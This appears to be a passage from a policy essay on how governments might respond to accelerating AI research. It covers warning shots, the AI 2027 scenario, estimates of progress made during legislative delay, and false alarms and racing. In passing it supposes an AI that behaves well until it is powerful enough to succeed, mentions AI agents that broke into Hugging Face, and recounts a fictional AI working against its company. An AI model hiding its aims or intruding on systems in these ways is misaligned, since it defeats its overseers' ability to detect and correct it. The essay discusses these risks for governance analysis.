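Employees can speak out sooner than any reporting schedule would require. But Coxon's warning included no measurement, whereas Joseph Darby's photographs from Abu Ghraib were hard to dispute. Legal protection for employees who take internal figures to a regulator would encourage similarly strong evidence, without requiring them to publish anything that rivals could use.

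### The debate about warning shots

Many people who worry about AI expect governments to act only after a warning shot. Chatham House holds a moderate version of this view. It thinks a significant disruption will probably be necessary to break the deadlock over international AI governance, but that not every disruption would be enough. In its view, a useful crisis would be easy to understand, affect all the major powers equally, and occur in a field with trusted experts and existing ways of coordinating.

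An acceleration would affect the major powers unequally, because it would put one company or country ahead. Rivals would be more likely to see it as a strategic advantage for the leader than as a shared misfortune.

Even a crisis that hurts many countries may lead to little international reform. Chatham House describes WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. The attack cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised how it responds to cyberattacks, but there was hardly any international reform because no institution had jurisdiction. An event can therefore make action possible if somebody has prepared for it, but it will not necessarily force action.

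A more pessimistic argument is that the right event may never come, or may come too late. A dangerous AI system might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed, so nobody would see a medium-sized failure first. People may also get used to each small increase in danger. The first concern looks weaker than it once did. AI systems are very good at some tasks and clumsy at others, and companies replace them often, so a system may try something harmful and fail. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were capable enough to do damage, but they were noticed. The second concern is stronger, because such incidents may come to seem normal and a clear warning could arrive too late for anyone to respond.

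Others note that international agreements have followed only some disasters, usually where an institution and a solution already existed, as after Chernobyl. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI disaster would quickly produce a treaty. It is a weaker argument against waiting for a domestic response, because a few American companies lead the field and the American government could regulate them without a treaty. The historical cases are also few, and people chose them because they were well known.

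Some optimists argue that leaders won't need a warning shot. Politicians could put off acting on most past disasters until they happened because their own lives were not at risk. If they believed that AI might kill them and their families, they would treat it like the threat of war. Supporters note that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

The nuclear example supports half of this argument. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the government eventually acted without waiting for an explosion, but it did so by building a bomb itself. Talks on international control began only after Hiroshima, and they failed. The argument also depends on leaders believing the warning, because people don't feel personally threatened by a danger they think is speculative, however large. Trump and Johnson had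 heard in September that AI might kill everyone, and both still put competition with China first.

### What moves the government in *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* is fiction by forecasters, so it can't show how a government would behave. It is still useful because it describes an acceleration month by month, including what officials know and what finally makes them respond. The leading company in the story is called OpenBrain.

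| Month in 2027 | Trigger | American response |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenBrain shows officials an AI that is almost as good as the best human hackers | AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and OpenBrain's defence contract gains security requirements |
| February | China steals the model | Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and the president orders cyberattacks on its Chinese rival |
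| August | Progress becomes too fast to ignore | Tighter controls on chip exports, wiretaps on OpenBrain's staff, and contingency plans |
| October | An employee leaks a memo saying that the newest AI may be working against the company | Congressional subpoenas, and a committee of officials and executives to oversee OpenBrain |

Officials respond to hacking and theft, which are familiar problems, until August, when the acceleration itself becomes the main trigger for their response. According to the text, a twofold or threefold research speed-up was "easy to dismiss" as the equivalent of hiring good personal assistants. By August, America's AI systems are multiplying research progress by 25.

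Those multipliers measure progress in algorithms, which accounts for about half of all AI progress in the scenario; the rest comes from more computing power. A fourfold speed-up in algorithms therefore amounts to roughly a twofold speed-up overall. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about overall progress, so it is closer to the scenario's fourfold algorithmic speed-up in March 2027 than to its earlier twofold one. By then only a small group in the scenario's government knows how capable the newest systems are.

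The public never reacts to the speed of research on its own. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved human-level AI and sells a cheap version. Investors rush in, commentators argue about what it means, and nothing slows the company down. The memo has a much larger effect because it comes from insiders and describes something wrong with a particular system. Afterwards, 20 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

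The leak is only one reason for the new oversight. The White House was already worried about the pace of change, OpenBrain's growing power and job losses. In Kingdon's terms, several problems lead to the same proposal, and the leak opens the policy window. The government sets up the committee by expanding an existing contract. According to a note in the scenario, Congress is too slow, too divided and too poorly informed to stop the company.

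Oversight also does not determine what happens next. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect AI, mainly because a Chinese company is only two months behind.

In 2026, company leaders, employees and an outside evaluator publicly discussed the acceleration while it was still around twofold, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain hides its progress until much later. The earlier disclosure should give governments more time. But the scenario's officials have excellent information by August and use it to race, so better information alone may not be enough.

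### How much progress would happen before a law?

A delay that was acceptable after an oil spill could do far more harm during an acceleration, because the problem would keep growing while Congress debated. To estimate how much it would grow, suppose an event on day 0 puts the acceleration on the agenda and nothing slows research until a law takes effect. A normal month is the progress made in one month at the pace of 2024 and most of 2025.

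In the first version, research continues at twice the normal pace. In the second it starts at twice that pace, and the extra part doubles every year:

*pace after t months = 1 + 2<sup>t/12</sup>*

Adding up the pace over *T* months gives:

*progress = T + (12 ÷ ln 2) × (2<sup>T/12</sup> − 1)*

| Delay | Calendar months | Progress at a constant double pace | Progress at a rising pace |
|---|---|---|---|
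| As long as the Patriot Act took (45 days) | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| As long as the Oil Pollution Act took (512 days) | 17 | 34 | 45 |
| The same, plus 18 months before the rules start | 35 | 70 | 147 |

The last row adds the 18 months before most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect. If the pace were rising, companies would make about twelve normal years of progress before the rules applied.

These are illustrations, and the rising pace could be too fast or too slow. Lifland and colleagues consider a path in which the AI-driven speed-up rises from 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November. The amount above 1 more than triples in those six months, far faster than doubling in a year. But a shortage of chips for experiments could stop the rise. Twelve years of progress would also not necessarily bring twelve years' worth of danger.

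Early disclosure is valuable because starting the whole process three months sooner removes the last three months of the delay, when research is fastest. In the 512-day case with a rising pace, this would avoid about ten months of progress at the normal pace. Roughly three months passed between Anthropic's August statement and METR's report.

Congress could also pass a law in advance that takes effect only when an indicator crosses a threshold. Regulators did something similar for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Chatham House describes how a bank whose score passes a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. An equivalent for AI would remove most of the political delay, but companies would have a strong incentive to dispute the measurement or stay just below the threshold. A rule that used several indicators would be harder to avoid.

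The assumption that nothing slows research in the meantime may also be too pessimistic. Companies can pause by themselves, as Anthropic briefly did, and a president can act without Congress. But these measures are easy to reverse, and a company that pauses alone may fear that its competitors will continue.

### False alarms and races

Acting sooner means acting on weaker evidence, so some alarms will be false. On 13 September, cnBeta reported a rumour, which Google had not confirmed, that Google DeepMind was close to recursive self-improvement. Kavukcuoglu's remarks in late November made the rumour look more plausible, but a government that had ordered an emergency pause in September would have had only the rumour to justify it.

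False alarms also make later warnings less believable. The AI Futures Project has already changed its view sharply once, and it might have to do so again if METR's lower estimates are right. Critics could then point to experts who predicted an explosion that did not happen, and politicians might ignore the next forecast even if it was better.

How a government should respond to a doubtful alarm depends on how burdensome the response is. Asking companies for more data is a small burden and would help show whether the alarm was real. A short delay before training a new model is more disruptive but does little lasting damage if the alarm was false. A long national ban could be very expensive, so it should require much stronger evidence. Governments can prepare such steps in advance, as flood agencies do when they issue a watch before ordering people to leave.

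A true alarm could be more dangerous than a false one if leaders respond by trying to win the race. Some readers would take news that an American company had doubled its research speed as a warning, but investors may give the company more money, and Chinese officials may conclude that they have to catch up. Sputnik had a similar effect in the United States.

*AI 2027* shows how a warning can turn into an argument for speed. The scenario describes a race that ends badly, but *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critical reply, observes that readers have widely taken it as a cautionary tale about competition with China. The reply cites an interview in which Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario.

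An event that drew public attention to the acceleration could therefore increase pressure both to control AI and to develop it faster. Leaders' response would depend partly on whether they could slow down without falling behind. Racing needs only money and permission, which a government can provide quickly, while a joint slowdown needs rivals to agree on limits and on how to check them. Racing would be the easier choice if nobody had worked out those terms before the event.
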